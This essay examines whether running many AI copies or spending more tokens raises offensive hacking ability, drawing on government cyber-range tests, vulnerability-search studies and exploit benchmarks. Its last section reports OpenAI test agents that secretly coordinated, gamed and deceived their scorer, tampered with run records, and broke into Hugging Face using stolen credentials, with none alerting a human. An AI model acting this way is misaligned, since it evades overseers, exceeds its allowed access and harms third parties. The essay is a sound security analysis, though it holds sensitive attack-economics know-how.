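A common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that it completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models in mid-2026, the same change increased it from roughly 2 hours to 14. These gains are proportionally similar, at about six and seven times. Across the past year's models, however, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which means older models gained proportionally less from the extra tokens.

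Epoch AI's formula for trading off training and running costs assumes that extra computing multiplies every model's output by the same factor. AISI's results don't fit that assumption well, at least when the extra computing goes into longer runs, because a weak model soon runs out of useful things to try. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer version of Mythos also levelled off, but only once it was near the end of the attack. Three models released between them were still making progress when they reached the limit. Extra computing therefore helps a better model more, which gives an attacker who has one more reason to spend on computing.

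The benefit of using more tokens also depends on feedback. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens improved the score by only about 0.3 points, because the model had little way of checking a medical answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts within a run added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Hacking provides a lot of this kind of feedback, since an attacker can test whether a stolen password works. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis were still improving at 50 million tokens. These hacking results are poor evidence about kinds of misuse where the model cannot tell whether it is making progress.

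### Repeating the whole attack

An attacker with enough money can give every copy the full 100 million tokens instead of splitting a budget between them. AISI's success rates on The Last Ones can be used to estimate how much this would add. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 6 and 7 for the two best models until then (CAISI, 2026).

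The table uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, with the observed success rate as the true chance of success, p, and assumes that the runs are independent.

| Model | Successes in 10 runs | Chance of at least one success in 3 runs | In 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 | 66% | 97% | 9 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 | 94% | over 99.9% | 4 |
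| Best model by July 2026 | 7 | 97% | over 99.9% | 3 |

Nine runs of Kimi K3 would have a 61% chance of completing the attack at least once, about the same as one run of the May version of Mythos. So running more copies can make up for a sizeable gap in capability here, at little expense. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run of Opus 4.6 at about $85. Even at that price, 29 runs would cost less than $2,500.

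Ten runs are too few to make these figures reliable, however. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's initial result as 2 of 10, and AISI's later post gave 3 of 10. That one extra success cuts the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from 14 to 9. The uncertainty is much greater for Kimi K3, whose one success in ten is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate between about 0.3% and 45%. At the bottom of that range, 29 runs would have only a 7% chance of producing at least one success.

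The assumption that runs are independent is more reasonable inside the test than outside it. All ten runs faced the same network, so the measured rate reflects how hard that network is for the model, and a failed run did not alert anyone, as it might in a real company. The rate applies only to this network, and the same model might have no chance against another.

Running a model many times also helps little if it stalls early. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 for a run of 100 million tokens, so an attacker could buy 71 runs for the price of one run of Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone with the hardware can run copies of) before Kimi K3. It cost about $46 and stalled around step 11 on average. AISI could not tell whether such models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the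 ability to keep to a long plan. If the problem is planning, a person or a better scaffold might get them past it, but extra copies working alone probably wouldn't.

### Harder networks and the models of late 2026

The Last Ones is an easy target in several respects. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI's designers deliberately left a path through it. AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

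AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for attackers. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

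Extra copies would have changed little on Zero Energy. Astra completes the attack every time, so a second copy cannot add much. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol give no sign that more attempts would have succeeded, though a small chance per run would be easy to miss. Repetition matters most when a model succeeds in some runs and fails in others. On The Last Ones, the leading models moved quickly through much of the range between never succeeding and always succeeding. None had completed the attack before April 2026, and by July the best completed it in 7 of 10 runs. Once a model succeeds reliably, further copies are useful for attacking more victims.

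Developers of closed models can limit that use by monitoring accounts and banning attackers, but they lose this control once a model's parameters are public. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, an open-weight model, had matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, so the number of copies an attacker can run now depends on the hardware they can get.

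## Finding and exploiting software flaws: more runs or a better model

The British tests measured whole attacks on simulated networks. Before many real attacks, the attacker must also find a vulnerability that the victim has not repaired and an exploit that uses it. Attackers can look for both on their own computers, where a failed run costs only money, so extra copies should help more here than almost anywhere else. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they help a great deal in finding vulnerabilities, but success in writing exploits has depended much more on having a better model.

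### How Anthropic divided the search

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described using Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. They put each program in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses.

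Carlini and colleagues told each copy to focus on a different file, because hundreds of copies with identical instructions might have reported the same vulnerability. Before assigning the files, they had the model rate each one from 1 (nothing in it could be vulnerable) to 5 (it did something risky, such as processing raw data from the internet). The copies started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list. A final copy read each report and filtered out vulnerabilities that were real but trivial.

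Dividing the files among the copies partly avoids the problem of correlated failure, because copies that behave alike can still find different vulnerabilities if they read different code. But they will all miss any kind of vulnerability that the model cannot recognise.

The search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old vulnerability that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old vulnerability cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker would have to pay for the whole search but would also get the other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, they cost less than $500 each on average.

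These 1,000 runs were mainly a way to cover a lot of code. They don't show how often Mythos would find the old vulnerability if it read the right file repeatedly, or whether an older model could have found it at the same cost.

Another of Anthropic's tests does compare models at an equal number of runs. Each model made one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3, but took full control of no programs. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It took full control of ten programs.

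### Exploits for Firefox

The largest gap between the two models appeared in a test on the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had earlier found crashes in version 147, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the vulnerabilities behind them in version 148. Anthropic then turned the old version into a test, according to its system card for Mythos, a technical report that accompanied the model. It sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran each model five times from each category, for 250 runs per model. To succeed fully, a model had to run code it chose in the part of Firefox that handles programs on web pages. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have been enough against an ordinary Firefox user.

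The percentages below come from hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all vulnerabilities | about 0% | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Partial or full success, all vulnerabilities | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Full success without the two most useful vulnerabilities | 0.8% | about 0% | 4.4% |
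| Partial or full success without those two | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |

In the main version of the test, Mythos succeeded fully in 181 runs and Opus 4.6 in two. An attacker usually needs only one working exploit, because it can be used on many victims. The number of Opus runs, n, that would match the chance of success of one Mythos run therefore comes from the formula for at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^n = 0.724, which gives n ≈ 160.

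The estimated success rate for Opus rests on only two successes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.9%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 45 to 1,300. Even so, the cost would not stop a serious attacker. Heelan paid about $30 a run for an older Opus model on a similar but easier task, and at that price 160 runs would cost $4,800.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the runs are independent. Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two vulnerabilities, whichever crash it started from. Opus 4.6 could use only one of them, and not reliably. So 160 runs of Opus would be 160 attempts to exploit one vulnerability. That might well work against Firefox 147. But if Mozilla had fixed only that vulnerability, the chance per run might have dropped to zero, and the attacker could have told this from bad luck only by paying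 for more runs.

When Anthropic removed both vulnerabilities from the test, Opus had no full successes and Mythos's full-success rate fell to 4.4%. At that rate, Mythos would need 67 independent runs for a 95% chance of at least one exploit, compared with three on the easier version. Running many copies therefore became more useful to the attacker with the better model when the target was harder. It was also more useful for the leading models on AISI's networks before those models became reliable.

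The overlap also makes the 181 successes much less useful than the total suggests. Nearly all of them relied on the same two vulnerabilities, so Mozilla could have made almost all of them useless with two repairs. Anthropic counted four different vulnerabilities that Mythos could exploit across both versions of the test.

Sonnet 4.6 did better after the two most useful vulnerabilities were gone. Anthropic read a few transcripts and guessed that Sonnet had identified those two as the most promising but lacked the skill to exploit them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly and made more progress. If that is right, copies of Sonnet in the original test tended to fail together because they all spent their effort on the same two vulnerabilities, which were too hard for them. An attacker who realised this could easily fix it by telling some copies to ignore the obvious candidates.

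Runs can follow different strategies and still start the same way. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same target. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, followed 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, but in 82 of them it attacked the same service first. Gemini followed 48 strategies and succeeded completely in 85% of its runs.

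Mythos also leads by a wide margin in other tests of exploit-writing, though usually by less than in the Firefox test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two academic benchmarks. ExploitGym contains 898 known vulnerabilities, and each model had two hours per vulnerability. Mythos exploited 157 of them in the intended way, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and each model had three tries under each of two sets of instructions. Mythos took full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard scaffold, though one did in two cases with a private scaffold.

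A third test used 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Each model had eight tries at each contract. Mythos exploited all 12 in simulation, while every other model failed all eight tries at the same contract. Eight tries are too few to rule out a small chance of success, but a model with even a one-in-three chance per try would very likely have succeeded at least once. Anthropic ran its own models in all three tests, and ExploitBench's makers checked the results on that benchmark.

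### Is security now a spending contest?

A week after the Mythos announcement, AISI published its result that models kept making progress on a simulated network up to 100 million tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the technology writer Drew Breunig argued from this result that security now resembles the "proof of work" used by cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. In proof of work, computers compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and whoever can make more guesses is more likely to win. Similarly, Breunig argued, a program's owner has to spend more tokens finding the ways in than an attacker will. In his view, "You win by paying more", and being clever doesn't help.

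This may make widely used open-source software safer than private code, because many companies can share the cost of searching it for flaws. But attackers also have more reason to spend money on a popular target. Breunig also expected software teams to add a final "hardening" stage, in which agents look for exploits until the budget is spent.

Breunig put the cost of one Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens, which is probably far too high. AISI later estimated that an Opus 4.6 run of the same length cost $85, or less than $1 per million tokens, and Heelan's costs were also about $1 per million. Mythos was several times more expensive than Opus, which doesn't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument, because a lower price makes it easier for attackers to enter the spending contest.

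Breunig's argument is weaker where it generalizes from one model's progress to a rule about spending. AISI measured how far a given model got in longer runs, but Breunig's conclusion holds only if extra spending keeps producing new vulnerabilities without limit, whatever the model.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that proof of work was the wrong analogy. In proof of work, enough guesses are guaranteed to produce an answer. He argued that repeated runs of an AI model on the same code take different paths at first, but the model will only ever take a limited number of useful ones. After enough runs, further runs add nothing because the model's intelligence is the limit. Sanfilippo expected the winners to be those with better models and earlier access to them.

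Sanfilippo's example was the OpenBSD vulnerability, which comes from several oversights that are harmless separately. To find it, a model has to work out how they combine. Sanfilippo tried GPT-OSS-120b, a cheap open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that weak models flagged one or two of the oversights without being able to explain why they were dangerous. Mid-strength models were less likely to flag anything, because they made fewer unfounded claims but still could not identify the real problem. Ranking models by how often they flag a problem would therefore place the weakest above the mid-strength ones.

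This is the case described earlier, in which a run has no chance of succeeding against some targets, so total successes level off however many runs an attacker pays for. Sanfilippo is surely right that such limits exist, but the example does not show where they are, and tests by two security companies provide contrary evidence.

### Cheap models on the vulnerabilities Mythos found

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published in April 2026, Stanislav Fort of AISLE argued that the choice of model matters less than the scaffold. He wrote that small models are good enough for much of the work of detection, and so cheap that a defender can use them to scan everything. He argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. AISLE has a commercial reason to make this argument, because it sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities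 using models from several developers.

To support this, AISLE gave eight cheap models the code containing two vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system, which Mythos had found and exploited. All eight models recognised it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The other, in OpenBSD, was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, the model that Sanfilippo later tried without success, explained it completely. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD vulnerability correctly, declared the OpenBSD code safe.

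AISLE had made the task far easier than a real search. It extracted the relevant function, so the models did not have to find it among thousands of files, and for FreeBSD it added hints about where the data came from and which part of it an attacker could control. Each model answered in a single reply without using tools. Fort acknowledges that these were not tests of searching a whole program, but argues that a good scaffold would isolate suspicious code in much the same way. That is partly true, since Anthropic also pointed each copy at one file. However, a scaffold has to do this for every suspicious piece of code, and most of those pieces contain no vulnerability.

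A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the old code and three times on the repaired code. All 18 runs on the old code found the vulnerability, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, while three of the other five models were wrong in every run on the repaired code.

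This greatly weakens the first result for most of the models, because a model that calls both versions vulnerable has not shown that it can tell them apart. The repaired code was an unusually hard test because it looked almost the same as the dangerous version, and ordinary safe code would probably cause fewer false alarms. But even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. If a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, it will produce about 500 false alarms and at most ten real finds. Running more copies will not reduce that ratio. Fort says the system around the model has to filter out the false alarms. This is easy for some vulnerabilities, because a standard tool can confirm that a program has mishandled its memory. Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox reports that Anthropic had checked this way with Opus 4.6.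 There is often no such tool for mistakes in a program's logic.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* described a more realistic test, also from a company that sells security software. Vidoc told Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 which file to examine, but each model divided the file into sections itself, and a separate agent then studied each section. Each model had three runs per vulnerability, at less than $30 per file. Both found the FreeBSD vulnerability every time, as well as one in Botan, a library of encryption code. Opus found the OpenBSD vulnerability in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Neither model got more than a partial answer on the other two of the five cases. Vidoc did not try to build exploits.

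So a model that was publicly available before Mythos existed could reliably find the OpenBSD vulnerability once it had the right file. For that model, the hard part of the original search was mostly covering the files, which more copies can do. GPT-5.4's three failures fit Sanfilippo's account, but a model with a 30% chance of success per run would also fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Fort and Sanfilippo reached opposite conclusions about GPT-OSS-120b from what seem to have been very few runs under different conditions. Neither reported how often the model succeeds when it reads the whole file many times.

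In June, after a US government order had led to the suspension of access to Mythos, AISLE made a stronger claim in Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. It claimed that its system matches Mythos at finding unknown vulnerabilities, though not at exploiting them, and cited the public record of who had reported vulnerabilities in real software. In OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE had found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three security releases. In the April release, AISLE received credit for five and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, each received credit for three, and AISLE found its three after Anthropic had finished its work there.

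Those are real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers accepted, which makes them better evidence than the April tests. They still don't provide a fair comparison of the models. AISLE had been searching since mid-2025, and the post doesn't include how much it spent or how much its staff contributed. It is also unknown how hard Anthropic looked at OpenSSL. Fort compared the work to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people checking every room will do as well as one genius. Anthropic also ran many copies in parallel, as Fort noted, so the comparison is between two large searches with different models, scaffolds and budgets.

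Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. By May, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations had risen to more than three times its 2025 level. But Anthropic was providing defenders with up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

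In one small check of this, Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in the data-transfer tool curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which vulnerabilities were serious. Both save human time, which extra copies of a weaker model would use up.

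### An experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment could largely settle the dispute. Researchers would choose real programs whose vulnerabilities no model could have seen in training, give a weaker and a stronger model the same scaffold, and run each one hundreds of times. They would plot the number of different confirmed vulnerabilities against total spending, including the cost of checking false alarms. If Breunig and Fort are right, the weaker model's total should keep rising until it reaches the stronger one's, whereas Sanfilippo's view implies that it will level off below that. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment for working exploits, since the result may well differ.

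In the closest study so far, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real program that passes requests to AI models. They ran each combination twice with the same search procedure. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time. After removing duplicates and checking the reports, they had 265 vulnerabilities. The table shows a few of the models.

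| Model | Vulnerabilities per run | False or unconfirmed reports | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Some cheap models found more than expensive ones, which supports Fort. One run of GLM-5.3-Flash found slightly more than one run of GPT-5.5, and an attacker could buy more than 20 runs of Flash for the price of one GPT-5.5 run. The same money would buy nearly 500 runs of Gemma, a small open-weight model at the bottom of the table, but nobody has tested whether 500 runs would ever find as much as one run of GPT-5.5.

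A second run usually found more vulnerabilities. On average, one run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 vulnerabilities per run and found 160 in total, so 82 turned up in both runs. That overlap allows a rough estimate of how many the model could find over many runs, using the mark-and-recapture method that biologists use to estimate fish populations. If all the vulnerabilities the model could find were equally easy to find, there would be about 121 × 121 / 82, or nearly 180 of them. Some are certainly harder to find than others, so the true limit is probably higher. Still, 180 is well short of the 265 that all the models found together, which somewhat supports Sanfilippo's idea of a ceiling. It also suggests that adding a different model may help more than a third or fourth run of the same one.

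Scaffolding partly made up for lower skill. Better instructions and a map of how the program's parts connect raised the number of vulnerabilities that Gemma found per run from 13 to 25.5. This was still less than a third of the 80 that GPT-5.5 found with or without the same help.

This study's evidence is limited because it did not include Mythos, two runs are too few to observe levelling off directly, and the models themselves rated how serious each vulnerability was, often too highly. It also measured only the discovery of vulnerabilities, not their exploitation.

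*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) used a more demanding task, in which an agent had to find a vulnerability in a real program, prove it by causing a crash, and repair it without breaking anything. Tests with only small budgets would not have shown the advantage of Claude Opus 4.5 over the less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5. With $1 per task, Sonnet succeeded 2% of the time and Opus 0.4%. At $5, they were about equal, at 10.4% and 11%. At $10, Sonnet reached only 10.6%, while Opus reached 19.2%, and with no spending limit Opus reached 34.1%.

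Sonnet had levelled off within a single run, but a second attempt at the tasks it had failed raised its total from 10.6% to 15.4%. For this attempt, it started fresh with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. Opus rose from 34.1% to 41.2% in the same way. No test gave the models a fresh start without these notes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from simply trying again. Even after the second attempt, Sonnet was still far below a single unlimited run of Opus.

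### When computing can replace hackers

Heelan's forecast that computing power, rather than the number of hackers, will soon limit attackers came from an experiment with models older than Mythos. In January 2026, Heelan gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits for it. The six scenarios differed in their goals and in which defences were switched on. Each model had ten runs, normally with a limit of 30 million tokens, or about $30 at Opus's prices.

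The agents produced more than 40 different exploits, and most of the scenarios took less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest one took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50, though that figure again leaves out the failed runs. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was nearer $150.

As the scenarios got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and reported running out of budget before reaching the limit of the models' ability. The target was QuickJS, and Heelan warned that the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex. In the Firefox test a few months later, Opus 4.6, a newer model from the same family, succeeded in only two of 250 runs, even with the browser's main defences missing. The limit on this harder target was the model's skill rather than the budget.

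The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences, as exploits written by human experts usually do. Heelan did not consider them new ways of defeating the defences in general, although the solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan.

Heelan set two conditions for tokens to replace hackers. The model must be able to search sensibly without human help, in an environment where it can experiment with suitable tools. There must also be a fast, accurate verifier, because a model relying only on its own judgement can raise false alarms, as happened with the repaired code.

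Heelan also distinguished between searching offline and acting inside a live network. Attackers can perfect an exploit in private, but they cannot fully rehearse the later stages of an intrusion, such as moving between machines, staying hidden and removing data. One mistake in those stages can end the attack.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each attempt inside a network has a 1% chance of reaching its goal and a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If neither happens, the attacker can try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

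0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%,

no matter how many attempts the attacker was prepared to make. Offline, the same 1% chance grows to 95% after 300 independent runs. A better model could raise the limit in the live network by succeeding more often, by making less noise, or both. With a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection per attempt, the attacker would eventually succeed half the time.

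Skill in offline work can also make the live part of an attack less risky for the attacker. Cheng and colleagues describe a Chrome vulnerability for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that two human experts had dismissed as too complicated. For an attacker who may get only one try at a victim, one reliable exploit would be more useful than a hundred unreliable ones.

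Heelan thought the January experiment showed little about live intrusions. He suggested judging whether AI models were ready for them by looking at a similar job, keeping large computer systems running, where a single mistake such as deleting the main database can also be irreversible. If companies began selling agents that did this job without supervision, the same models could probably handle much of an intrusion as well. In January, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

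The limit in the calculation applies to one victim at a time. An attacker shut out of one company can try another, and a 5% chance of breaching each of 1,000 companies would still mean about 50 successful intrusions. Detection protects a particular victim from repeated attempts much better than it protects everyone from an attacker who will accept any target.

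## The break-in at Hugging Face by about 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human attacker directed the agents, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, so this was not misuse. It matters here because about 1,200 agents, nearly all copies of one model, found a way to share what they learned, whereas each copy worked alone in most of the tests described so far. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

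*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used the agents' messages and transcripts to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

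The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark on which Mythos did much better than Opus 4.6. In each task, an agent must use a specific vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability offers no route to the flag. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 tasks, or 22% of the total.

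OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. It intended each agent to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents did share an internal store from which they could install software packages. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another there, starting with a request for a missing file. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI's security staff investigated, rebuilt the store and wiped the old notes. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the notes mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

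On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the automatic scorer would check how they obtained the flag. Much of their later work was meant to deceive the scorer, and some agents tampered with the records of their own runs for the same reason.

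The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 server processes in all.

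At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is an average of only about 25 per agent across 700 agents. The true number is probably higher, because Hugging Face relied on whatever logs it could recover from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests, though OpenAI says they also downloaded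 four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### What the agents gained from one another

About ten hours after the message board began, its founder heard from another agent with the same task and a much larger token budget. The founder shared its notes, and the newcomer began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, and nine of them had at some point received work traceable to the newcomer. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators took over and agents specialised in separate parts of the job.

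Discoveries spread quickly among the agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when an agent confirmed that the malicious dataset worked, and the share soon rose above 90%. Agents could also use methods and credentials they had not found themselves. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the method for running commands and used it on a different server process, and another used a credential from the board to read protected data.

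Later agents could also use what earlier ones had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access, without having to repeat the work that had produced it.

Agents also pooled their observations to work out why their test machines sometimes crashed and restarted, in case a restart would load an easier version of their task. One early explanation was a shortage of memory, but it lost support when some agents reported restarts that happened with enough memory available. An agent working alone might have seen only one restart, or none, and been unable to test the explanation.

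The most unusual gain came from agents that gave up their own runs. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could watch the scorer and then use what it saw. But an agent could use a message board to arrange for information to reach the others after its run ended. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. A dozen or more agents offered help to one volunteer, whose final submission revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Another agent agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left.

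Many of these volunteers had already seen their flag by improper means and believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so their help was not entirely selfless. But Wijk and colleagues still found many cases where agents helped others with no clear benefit to their own task.

### What working together cost

The agents had some of the same problems as any large group. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and one agent created a personal mailbox to cope with the clutter, but nobody used it. Five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and this time the practice spread. The agent that had taken over the founder's notes complained of duplicated effort. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated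 another, 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

Their large number also made the agents easier to notice. Their heavy use of the package store had caused the outage of 4 July, in which they lost their earlier messages and their administrator access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists parallel execution and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. The agents' shared base was also a weakness, because all the remaining agents lost access together once Hugging Face had revoked their credentials and had the outside machine shut off.

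The agents' biggest mistake was a shared belief that OpenAI was checking how they obtained their flags. OpenAI had not set up that check, so any agent could have passed its task by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to defeat the check. They might have made the same mistake in isolation, since each could read the ExploitGym paper. But agents on the board also warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task, which spread the mistake to agents that had not read the paper. This is the correlated failure described earlier, made worse by communication.

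Refusals by individual agents hardly hindered the group. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and took no part, and another that would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. A third asked on the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the stolen credentials vetoed this as social engineering, and the email was never sent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

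A human gang of 700 would probably contain a few people who refused to go along or told the police. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same choice, so an attacker who gets one copy to cooperate can expect most of the others to do the same. Likewise, if a model reliably refuses, nearly every copy would refuse.

### Why the formula for independent runs does not apply

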